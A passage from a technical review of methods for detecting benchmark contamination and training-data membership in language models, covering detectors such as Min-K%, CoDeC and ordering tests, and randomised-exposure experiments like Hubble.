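To test this, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%. Detection improved greatly, but this filter also selects unusual texts, so members and non-members no longer match. Meeus and colleagues later ran their blind classifier on the same kinds of sets. The table compares its results with those of the best of Duan and colleagues' five detectors on the largest model.

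| Source | Best detector, ordinary non-members | Blind, ordinary non-members | Best detector, low-overlap non-members | Blind, low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| PubMed Central | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Web pages | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

On GitHub, the blind classifier does almost as well as the detectors, even with ordinary non-members. Duan and colleagues had already removed non-members that were near-copies of training text, and because so much code is duplicated, the non-members that remained were mostly unusual. The detectors' one apparent success on the random split may therefore be another case where members and non-members were different kinds of text. On Wikipedia and web pages, the detectors beat the blind classifier by more, so some of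 the improvement may come from the model having seen the text in training.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose members and non-members by their order in training, which avoided filtering the non-members separately. Pythia's developers shuffled the data, so text from before and after any point in the first pass should be alike. The team used checkpoints saved near the end of that pass, and treated text the models had already trained on as members and text still to come as non-members. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

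On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six detectors tested did significantly better than chance. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a true AUC of 0.52, and its results are consistent with the small positive results Duan and colleagues found for similar models.

### OLMo-Detect

The Pythia results cover only pretraining, but developers now train models in several stages. *OLMo-Detect*, from October 2026, covers pretraining, mid-training on selected high-quality data, and post-training. It uses OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute has published the data for every stage.

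The researchers first selected the non-members, taking candidates from held-out parts of the training datasets or from material in the original sources that the developers had not used. Where the developers had applied a quality threshold, the researchers chose rejected texts just below it. They then searched the full training data and dropped any candidate if at least 20% of its 13-word runs appeared there. The remaining texts had an average overlap of 5.3%.

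Next, they selected members with quality scores, word frequencies and, where available, dates similar to those of the non-members. The two sets had the same number of texts and nearly the same number of tokens. An optimisation program searched for the set of members whose vocabulary was closest to that of the non-members. A blind word-count classifier trying to tell the two sets apart had an average AUC of 0.50 and was within 0.02 of chance on all nine kinds of data.

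The study tested 18 detectors, three of them trained on labelled members and non-members, on models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The simple zlib score and one of the trained detectors tied for the best AUC, 0.68. Min-K% scored 0.66 and loss 0.65, while Min-K%++, the best published method on WikiMIA, scored only 0.56. Detection worked somewhat better on larger models: the untrained detectors' average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but was only 0.61 at 32 billion.

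Training detectors on labelled examples helped little. The best trained detector's score fell from 0.68 to 0.61 when its examples came from different kinds of data than the texts it classified. An auditor therefore needs texts from the same source as the suspect text, some known to be in the model's training data and some known not to be.

The kind of data mattered much more than the training stage. The table averages the results for detectors with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

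| Data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| GSM8K problems with worked solutions, from post-training | 0.90 |
| GSM8K problems, from mid-training | 0.88 |
| Competition mathematics with worked solutions | 0.74 |
| Java code | 0.64 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Mathematics questions on Stack Exchange | 0.61 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

Among mathematical texts, only problems from purpose-built datasets were easy to detect. This is encouraging for contamination detection, because these datasets resemble benchmarks. GSM8K was even easier to detect in the newer OLMo 3, where the five best untrained detectors averaged 0.97 and 0.99 on the two models tested.

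Repetition does not fully explain the pattern. General web pages appeared about nine times each in the training data, compared with six times for the GSM8K problems and 1.5 times for the competition problems. However, these counts include only exact copies, not rewordings. Developers often make new training problems from GSM8K's training set, so the models may have seen many variants of its problems.

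The detector ReCaLL was badly wrong on GSM8K. It places a known non-member before the text being tested and measures how much this disrupts the model's predictions, assuming the disruption is greater for members. Its AUC was 0.10, so it ranked a tested non-member above a member 90% of the time. The added text was another problem in the same format, and it served as an example that helped the model predict the member.

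The researchers also made mismatched versions of seven kinds of data by choosing the members at random instead of matching them. The AUC of one detector changed by 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC for loss by 0.29 and lowered it for the zlib score by 0.31. A mismatched test can therefore make a detector look better or worse, and nobody can correct for the mismatch without knowing which.

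#### Texts of equal difficulty

Two sets of text with matching vocabulary can still differ in how easy they are to predict, because the same words can form conventional or strange sentences. *OLMo-Detect* did not match difficulty directly, and it applied its overlap filter only to the non-members. Some of the remaining detection success may come from members that would be easier to predict even for a model that had not trained on them.

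*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. The team formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length, source and difficulty, judging difficulty by how well an earlier version of OLMo 2 1B predicted them. They chose one document from each pair by coin flip, then repeated the model's official mid-training with the chosen documents in place of a small part of the original data. The published model had the same training without these documents, so it could be an almost ideal reference, much like the clean models in Hubble.

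For 4,832 pairs of documents, one of which the model had trained on once, loss and the zlib score both had an AUC of 0.52, and Min-K% had 0.53. The best method without a reference model reached 0.57. Difficulty may explain only part of the difference from *OLMo-Detect*, which included larger models and repeated texts. Comparison with the published model raised the AUC to 0.77, which shows that a single exposure had changed the model. The other methods could not separate that change from ordinary variation between documents.

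In the experiment, the model also became better at predicting documents it had never seen. The inserted data consisted mostly of arXiv papers, and the model's improvement on unseen arXiv papers was larger than the additional improvement from including a paper in the training data. Without unseen papers for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken this general improvement for proof that the model had trained on a particular paper.

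### Reasoning models

Most leading models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer. To build these reasoning models, developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions first. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and the training software rewards those with correct answers.

In 2025, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors after each step. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on other data plus half the questions from each of six benchmarks, and held out the other half as non-members. The detectors scored answers the model wrote during the test, because an outside auditor would not have the worked solutions used in training.

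| Detector | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC after reinforcement learning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Longer reinforcement learning reduced the scores further, and the detectors without a reference model performed close to chance. The model now assigned higher probabilities to its answers to both seen and unseen questions, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

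The exposed model kept more than half of its benchmark advantage after reinforcement learning, although the detection performance of loss and Min-K% fell more than halfway to chance. Before reinforcement learning, the exposed model averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on clean data. After both models had reinforcement learning on clean data, the averages were 45.6% and 40.5%.

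Detection was also poor when models were exposed to the benchmark questions at the end of training. The researchers fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on half the questions, with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but even the best detector had an average AUC of only about 0.60. The models' probabilities had risen by similar amounts for the seen and unseen questions. The study suggests that the models learned ways of reasoning that helped with both, in which case recall does not explain all of the rise in their scores.

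Results for single benchmarks in this study are imprecise. The two AIME mathematics tests have 30 questions each, with 15 in each of the groups being compared, so an AUC near chance has a standard error of about 0.11 by the usual approximation. The averages over six benchmarks are more reliable. Reinforcement learning lowered the average AUC by 0.14 for loss and Min-K%.

Models can also see test data during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this training does not aim to make particular texts more probable, so probability is a poor guide to what the model has seen. It proposes comparing a model's initial reasoning with the reasoning it writes after criticising that first attempt, because the two differ more on unseen questions. The method worked on the study's own benchmark, but *OLMo-Detect*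 later reported an average AUC of 0.47 for it on two sets of post-training data.

Reinforcement learning does not remove every trace of the training text. Banaei and colleagues put their model and the published one through the full official post-training, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the average effect of having seen a document was still 89% as large as before. They had the exact text of each document and a reference model with the same post-training. Someone investigating a commercial reasoning model would usually have neither the worked solutions it trained on nor such a similar reference model.

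### What a result can support

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few of the texts are members. Let m be the share of members among the texts tested, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged texts that are really members is

m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f).

Banaei and colleagues detected 3.8% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using their near-ideal reference and one threshold for all documents. If an auditor ran this detector on 100,000 documents, of which 200 were members, it would flag about 8 members and 998 non-members, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be members. If half the documents were members, 79% of those flagged would be members. An isolated match from a large search is therefore very weak evidence, even with a much better reference than outsiders normally have.

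A threshold detects more members when it is set using non-members from the same source. Unseen arXiv papers tended to score high, so a single threshold strict enough to exclude them missed most members from other sources. Setting a separate threshold for each group of documents raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 16.5%. The rate reached 52% for Stack Exchange posts but was still only 5.5% for whole arXiv papers.

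Text is also easier to detect when the model has seen it repeatedly. With the same reference, the detection rate for arXiv papers rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. They suggest that a detector could identify a widely copied benchmark question but would probably miss one the model had seen once.

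An auditor can treat a high score as evidence of exposure when unseen texts from the same source score much lower and a blind classifier cannot tell the two groups apart. A close reference model makes the test stronger. The test does not measure how much the exposure raised a benchmark score.

Failing to detect a text does not show that a model was not trained on it. In Duan and colleagues' study, the detectors did little better than chance even though every member was in the training data. The results were also sensitive to small changes in the text. When the team replaced one token in each member with a random token and scored the altered texts by loss, none passed a threshold that 10% of real non-members passed. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, only about 2.5% of the texts passed. A low score is therefore especially weak evidence against a leak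 when people have reworded the test.

These methods also need the probability of each token, which many companies do not provide for their hosted models. When they are available, combining the weak signals from many texts can give much stronger evidence than any single text.

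## Detecting a whole dataset instead of a single text

A detector that barely beats chance on a single text can still help someone who suspects that a model trained on a whole benchmark, because small differences add up over many texts. Suppose members score higher than non-members by an average of d standard deviations. Averaging over n texts leaves this difference unchanged but divides the random variation by √n. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, then

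AUC = Φ(d√n / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUC is now the probability that the average of n members exceeds the average of n non-members. With d = 0.071, it is 0.52 for single texts, 0.69 for averages of 100 texts and 0.94 for averages of 1,000.

Averaging over many texts makes any consistent difference between two sets easier to detect, whatever its cause. Comparing 1,000 old texts with 1,000 new ones could therefore produce strong apparent evidence of memorisation just because the texts differ in date. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by comparing the suspect set with held-out texts from the same source. Most benchmarks have no such held-out set, so other methods make comparisons within the benchmark itself.

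### The order of the questions

Benchmark authors usually publish their items in a file with a fixed order. A model trained on that file learned to predict each item after the one before it, so it may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this difference.

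The simplest version joins all the items into one long text in the published order and records the probability the model gives it. It then does the same for m random reorderings and calculates

p = (1 + number of reorderings more probable than the published order) / (m + 1).

With 99 reorderings, p is 0.01 if the published order is the most probable of all.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the authors made the file. For a model that has not seen the file, the published order is then another random order, with a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first among 100 orders. Someone who treats p ≤ 0.05 as evidence of contamination will therefore wrongly flag at most 5% of clean models.

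This test compares the published file with reorderings of the same items, so it needs no unseen text, and differences in date, style or difficulty cannot affect the result.

Very small p-values would require billions of reorderings, so Oren and colleagues also designed a faster version. It divides the file into r consecutive blocks and shuffles the items within each one. For block i, it calculates

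sᵢ = log p(block i in published order) − average log p(block i shuffled).

A standard t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero, using t = s̄ / (σ/√r), where s̄ is their average and σ their standard deviation. The guarantee is now approximate and requires independent items, but a modest preference in most blocks can produce a very small p-value overall.

To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserted ten shuffled test sets into the training data between 1 and 100 times each. They divided each test set into 50 blocks, which gives about 20 items per block for a set of 1,000, and used 51 reorderings of each block.

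| Test set | Items | Copies in training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.48 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.46 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | Too small to compute |

The test missed every set with a single copy. In a further experiment, it detected some sets with two copies and became fairly reliable at about four. A leak that small can still matter, since four copies were enough to raise scores in Bordt and colleagues' experiment.

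#### Where the ordering test fails

If the published order is not random, the test can flag a clean model. For example, a file may group questions by topic, and a question about volcanoes is easier to predict after another question about volcanoes. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for models that could not have trained on them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues excluded those files, but a benchmark's creators could prevent the problem by shuffling the items before publication and saying so.

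The test also misses leaks that do not preserve the order of the questions. A model may have seen the questions one at a time on forums, in paraphrase, or in a reshuffled copy of the file. Any of these could raise its score without making the published order more probable.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran about 30 tests, and at least one p-value that low would occur by chance in about 3% of such batches. The other results make it unlikely that the training data contained many verbatim copies of the benchmark files, but they provide little evidence about whether it contained scattered questions.

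### Adding other items as context

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which measures how a model's predictions change when another item from the same dataset comes first. The method does not depend on the order of items in the file. If the model has not trained on the dataset, the extra item helps it predict the format, style and vocabulary of the text that follows. If it has, it has already learned these, and the extra item may interfere with its recall of that text.

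For each item x in a dataset of N items, CoDeC records the average log probability of the tokens in x, first alone and then after another randomly chosen item c:

Δ(x) = log p(x | c) − log p(x).

The score is the share of items that the context made harder to predict:

S = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If context lowers the probability of 850 items out of 1,000, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues ignore the first ten tokens of each item, where the switch between texts affects the predictions, and average Δ over five choices of context.

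In one example, a Pythia model assigned higher probability to most of the tokens in an unseen GSM8K problem about the number of pupils in a class when a problem about ticket prices came first. The model assigned lower probability to nearly every token in a physics abstract from its training data when it followed another abstract from that data. Both abstracts were about trapping atoms.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated datasets in the training data from newer ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.90 for the zlib score, 0.79 for Min-K% and 0.76 for loss. Nearly all the training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all the newer ones below 60%. The team treats scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous and recommends comparing several models on the same dataset.

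The newer datasets differ from the training data in ways other than being unseen, so the team also fine-tuned four models on particular datasets. The scores of those datasets rose above 90%. Training must have caused the change, because the text stayed the same. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, a 2025 paper, detects contamination by fine-tuning a model on a benchmark and measuring how much its internal representations of the items change. They change less if the model has already seen the items.

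#### Familiar items or a familiar kind of text

CoDeC mainly detects familiarity with a kind of text, which could come from legitimate training on similar questions. A high score therefore does not show that the model trained on the items being tested. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on some MMLU questions, MMLU questions it had not trained on also scored high. In OLMo 7B, the scores of training datasets had almost reached their final values after about 2% of training, when the model could have trained on only a small part of each dataset.

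One result suggests that the method can sometimes distinguish a benchmark's training set from its test set. A small Qwen 2.5 model scored 100% on GSM8K's training set but only 27% on its test set. Qwen's developers had deliberately trained on the training set and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. But the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45% on the training set, below the 80% threshold.

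Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models score lower because they depend less on memorisation. The Qwen result could also mean that CoDeC is less sensitive to exposure in larger models. If so, the scores below 20% that they report for a 253-billion-parameter model are weak evidence that its training data was clean.

CoDeC can also fail because of how a model or dataset is built. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on everything, because it kept predicting that the text would end and a chat would begin. A dataset made of copies of one text scores 0% even if the model trained on it, since the context already contains the text. A mixture of four unrelated sources scored around 50%, although each scored below 20% alone.

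ReCaLL's failure on GSM8K in *OLMo-Detect* is another reason to be cautious about CoDeC. An extra problem in the same format helped more with members than with non-members, whereas CoDeC relies on the opposite effect.

### Using only the words a model produces

Both CoDeC and the ordering test need token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, introduced a version of the context test that uses only the model's output. It works as follows:

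1. For each document, find the three other documents in the dataset that share the most vocabulary with it, and take 100 tokens from each as context.
2. Choose up to 16 positions in the document.
3. At each position, give the model the true text up to that point and ask for the next token, once with the context and once without.
4. Record δ = +1 if the context turns a wrong prediction into a correct one, −1 if it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

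The score is

S = (1 − μ) / 2,

where μ is the average of the δ values that are not zero. This equals the share of changes that were for the worse. In a patent text from Pythia's training data, context corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, which gives a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change when the model receives context, so choosing positions at random wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose positions where the correct token and at least one token before it also appear together in the context, starting with the longest matches. If both the document and the context contain "a semiconductor testing system", "system" is a good candidate. This method matched the accuracy of random selection with about a third as many queries. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 100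 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

The team tested 11 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile or on Dolma, another public corpus. The table gives the average AUC for separating datasets in the training data from newer ones.

| Method | What it needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | Output only | 0.95 |
| Completing a passage word for word | Output only | 0.73 |
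| SimMIA | Output only | 0.67 |
| SA-MIA | Output only | 0.56 |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 0.96 |
| zlib score | Token probabilities | 0.76 |

The earlier output-only methods let the model write freely and compare the result with the original. This requires near-verbatim recall, which is rare for text a model has seen once. Lau and colleagues instead supply the true text before every prediction, so one wrong word does not affect the predictions after it.

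The method's AUC was only 0.78 for single documents. If the scores within a dataset were independent, averaging 100 of them would separate the datasets almost perfectly. The actual AUC after averaging was 0.95, which suggests that subject and style shift all the scores in a dataset together. Averaging does not correct such a shift.

With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of unseen datasets, the method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. These totals count each dataset once per model, and the 129 seen cases come from only 19 parts of the two corpora, so the results are less certain than they would be if every case were a different dataset.

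#### New text or unseen text

The main objection is that all the unseen datasets are newer than the models' training data, so date alone could produce the pattern the method relies on. A news article from 2025 contains names that an older model would not predict. Similar articles in the context contain those names, so adding them corrects many errors. Older text has fewer unfamiliar details, so the model starts with more correct predictions that added context can make worse, even if it never trained on that text.

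Lau and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that a difference in subject or style would not easily explain why context makes predictions worse on seen datasets. They also ran a blind classifier, which had an AUC of 0.72. At a false-alarm limit of 5%, it detected none of the seen datasets, while their method detected 89%. But with fewer than 20 unseen datasets, that limit allows no false alarms, so a single newer dataset with a very high score is enough to reduce the blind classifier's detection rate to zero.

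The team answers this better in their appendix, where they fine-tuned Pythia-410M on GSM8K, on MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), on both, or on neither. A blind classifier can tell GSM8K's mathematics problems from programming tasks whatever the model was fine-tuned on, so a method that responded only to the text would give the same result for all four models.

| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K score | MBPP score | AUC |
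|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The scores tracked exposure to the dataset rather than the type of text. In a larger experiment, the team fine-tuned each of 14 models four times, randomly choosing which of 16 datasets newer than the Pile to include each time. Across the resulting 56 models, the method's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for CoDeC. The zlib score's AUC fell to 0.55, which suggests that some of its earlier success came from differences between old and new datasets.

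These experiments show that the score responds to exposure, but they don't show how much of the original 0.95 was due to exposure. Fine-tuning on a few small datasets leaves a much stronger trace than including them in a huge pretraining corpus. In the random experiment, counting correct predictions without any context outperformed the context method, with an AUC of at least 0.92 using the same number of queries. On the original pretrained models, the same count reached an AUC of at most 0.79.

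A more direct check would be to score held-out text from the Pile, which has the same sources and dates as the training text. Lau and colleagues consider such splits unsuitable because the held-out and training texts share so many phrases. That overlap makes the two harder to separate, but if the held-out text also scored high, the result would show that the method detects a familiar kind of text, as CoDeC seems to.

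#### Tests on commercial models

Lau and colleagues also tried the method on five commercial models, for about $133 in total. A chatbot normally answers a text instead of continuing it, so they used prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply. Some companies have since withdrawn this feature for newer models.

The team describes the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as unreliable. Even with prefill, about 93% of their replies without context were in the voice of an assistant, and the models gave the correct next token at only about 1% of positions. The scores therefore mostly reflect when each model stopped continuing the text. For example, Opus 4.5's perfect score of 1.00 on MATH-500 came from three changed predictions in a single document.

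The other three models did continue the text, but their scores do not clearly separate old material from new.

| Dataset | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Competition mathematics from 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

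All three models almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, yet its scores are close to those for the 2026 Reddit posts. Low scores for GSM8K and MMLU are therefore no evidence that these benchmarks were absent from training. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models predict ordinary text so well that context changes few of their predictions, which leaves little to measure. The developers of Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not published training cutoffs, so these two models may have seen even the 2026 texts in training.

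### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers who have a copy of the model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text, as well as its predictions. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used activations to track how strongly a model favours each digit as it works towards the answer to a mathematics problem. On problems they labelled as contaminated, the models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers.

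A small classifier trained on these patterns flagged 96% of the contaminated problems for Qwen-2.5-7B and 6% of the clean ones. It still flagged 63% of the contaminated problems after paraphrasing, but only 20% after translation into French. However, the clean problems were newer than the models, and the contaminated ones were those whose wording the model could complete exactly, so the classifier may have learned differences in date or predictability.

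*Excess Separability* describes a method designed to control for such differences. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell suspect items from reference items using the model's activations at each layer. The method takes these activations at the end of the question, before the answer, so that the probe cannot use how well the model predicts the answer.

The probe will also use any difference in the text itself. To estimate how much this contributes, the method splits a set of unseen reference items into two groups that differ from each other in wording about as much as the suspect items differ from the reference items. A second probe then tries to tell these groups apart. The model has seen neither group, so any success must come from the text. The final statistic is

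T = Σ wₗ (Aₗ − Bₗ), with Σ wₗ = 0,

where Aₗ is the accuracy of the main probe at layer l and Bₗ is that of the second probe. The weights wₗ sum to zero, so a difference that is equally visible at every layer cancels out. The method gives no verdict if a classifier using only the text can easily separate the suspect and reference items. This ruled out WikiMIA, where such a classifier was 86% accurate.

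The method's hardest test used models that Oren and colleagues had trained on part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. The included items were chosen at random and could hardly be identified from the text alone. The probe found no significant signal after training on 50 copies. After seven copies, one of two tests gave p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.07 once the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the second probe's results. The ordering test had detected the 50 copies with a p-value too small to compute, so the probe's negative result does not mean that the model had retained nothing.

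## Experiments that assign test items to training at random

Anyone who examines a finished model has to rule out other differences between the texts it trained on and those it did not train on. Researchers who control the training can avoid this problem by choosing at random which test items to include in the training data.

Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each of 1,000 questions, adds the heads to the training data and withholds the tails. A hard question is as likely to go in as an easy one, and the same is true of questions that are long, famous or badly worded. After training, the developer calculates

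effect of exposure = accuracy on included questions − accuracy on withheld questions.

The two groups can still differ by chance, but the likely size of that difference is easy to calculate. If the model would have answered 60% of the questions correctly without the leak, the standard error of the difference between the groups' scores is about 3.1 points with 500 questions in each group, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 10 points. Writers of a matched test cannot make this calculation, because they can check only for the differences they think of.

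### Hubble

Wei, Godbole and colleagues released Hubble, a set of paired models, in October 2025. The core set has eight models, with a clean and an exposed version for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text). The team inserted book passages, biographies and items from several benchmarks into the exposed models' training data.

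The team randomly assigned each test item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies in the training data, with fewer levels for small benchmarks. It also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, and dropped short test items that already appeared in the corpus. Items assigned zero copies were therefore absent from the training data, at least word for word. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and models trained with them did about as well on general tests as models trained without them.

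Researchers can also compare the clean and contaminated models in each pair on the same questions, so that chance differences in difficulty between the leaked and withheld groups don't affect the result. Comparing the two models on the withheld questions also shows whether leaking the others changed those scores.

#### Accuracy by number of copies

The later simulations by Wei, Li and colleagues show how much exposure helped the 8-billion-parameter model with the larger corpus. In each simulated test, 30% of the questions had leaked, and the team measured the difference between the resulting score and the clean model's. Dividing that difference by 0.3 gives a rough estimate, in percentage points, of how much accuracy rose on the leaked questions.

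| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, with written answers) | 8 | 39 | 80 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 6 | 21 | 44 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3 | 17 | 19 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references), completed sentences | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| WinoGrande, multiple choice | 5 | 6 | 13 |

The figures for a single copy are the least reliable, because the original errors include chance disagreements between the two models. If the models disagreed at random on a fifth of the leaked questions and exposure had no effect, this calculation would still give about 4 points. Only PopQA and MMLU are clearly above that. However, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA in the models trained on the smaller corpus. A single copy is also hard to detect. With the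 larger corpus, a loss-based detector had an AUC of 0.53 for MMLU questions with one copy and 0.86 for those with 16.

At the highest doses, the number of questions the model would have got wrong without exposure to them often limits the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on MMLU without exposure, so exposure could add at most about 46 points, and it added about 44. On PIQA, the model scored about 80% without exposure, and exposure added about 18 of the remaining 20 points. PopQA leaves much more room for improvement because a model has to write the answer and cannot guess from a list.

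#### Effects on other questions

Training on leaked questions taught the models little about the tasks. On withheld questions, the exposed models did no better than the clean ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag, and they did worse on WinoGrande.

WinoGrande's items come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. For example, in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The team inserted only one sentence from each pair into the training data. The models then did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on unrelated unseen sentences, as they would if they remembered the answer and ignored the changed word. When items were inserted as multiple-choice questions but the same items were tested as completed sentences,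 accuracy also fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

Random assignment does not prevent bias if an inserted item reveals the answer to a withheld one. This happened with ELLie, a test of sentences with missing words. Many items shared the same first sentence, but the team had assigned them different numbers of copies. The clean models scored almost zero, while the exposed models scored over 50% even on withheld items. Comparing inserted with withheld items would have greatly underestimated the effect of exposure, so the team ruled out using ELLie to study how the effect varies with the number of copies. Assigning related items as a group would have avoided the problem.

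#### Corpus size and timing

On nearly all tasks, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion, so a count of copies is hard to interpret without the size of the corpus. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised items after fewer copies than the smaller models did.

To study timing, the team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the test items and other texts during only one half or one quarter of each model's training. The model given the insertions in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one given them in the last quarter had memorised more than a model given them throughout. Similarly, in versions saved during training, memorisation of Wikipedia passages and news sentences with 256 copies peaked after the last insertion and then declined.

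Leaks near the end of training are therefore more likely to affect a score. This matters because developers often save their best data for the end, including the mathematics problems and written solutions that most resemble benchmarks.

### Answers that a model has to write

In most of Hubble's test items, a model chooses between given answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which a model has to write a solution. They put the whole test set into the training data between 0 and 3,162 times, rather than splitting the problems at random. They trained a separate model for each number of copies and compared the models on the same problems. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The study trained only one model for each combination of model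 size and number of copies, so the results cannot show how much scores vary between training runs.

The models were small, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. With up to 10 copies, their accuracy stayed close to that of the clean models, which was almost zero. At around 100 copies, their accuracy jumped and they solved nearly all the problems.

These are very high levels of contamination. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest model's. At the largest model's rate, a corpus of 100 billion tokens would contain about 1,450 copies. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, four copies were enough to raise multiple-choice scores in models of similar size. A weak memory can change which of a few options a model picks, but a model that cannot do the mathematics has to recall a solution token by token.

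The models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. Schaeffer and colleagues gave them the same problems in different words, then with different numbers. Accuracy was at most 0.04% at every dose in that check, up to 316 copies.

Exposure affected the models' predictions long before it affected their accuracy. The team fitted a curve to the loss on the test solutions for each dose:

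L = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For clean models, E was 3.594. Almost all the exposed models, including those with a single copy, had a lower loss than that. The team infers that one copy can be worth more than unlimited computing power spent on clean text. This depends on extending a curve with three fitted numbers far beyond the five small models behind it, and the models with one copy still solved almost no problems.

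Further training could hide a leak. Training on more web text weakened the effect, as it had in earlier experiments. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen the test fewer than 10 times, but worsened them for models that had seen it more often. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily exposed models were therefore learning something general while forgetting memorised solutions, so a falling test score would have been a misleading measure of their ability.

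The team also found that widely used scoring software marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. This fault was fixed in August 2025, so the software's earlier scores may be too low.

#### Sampling temperature

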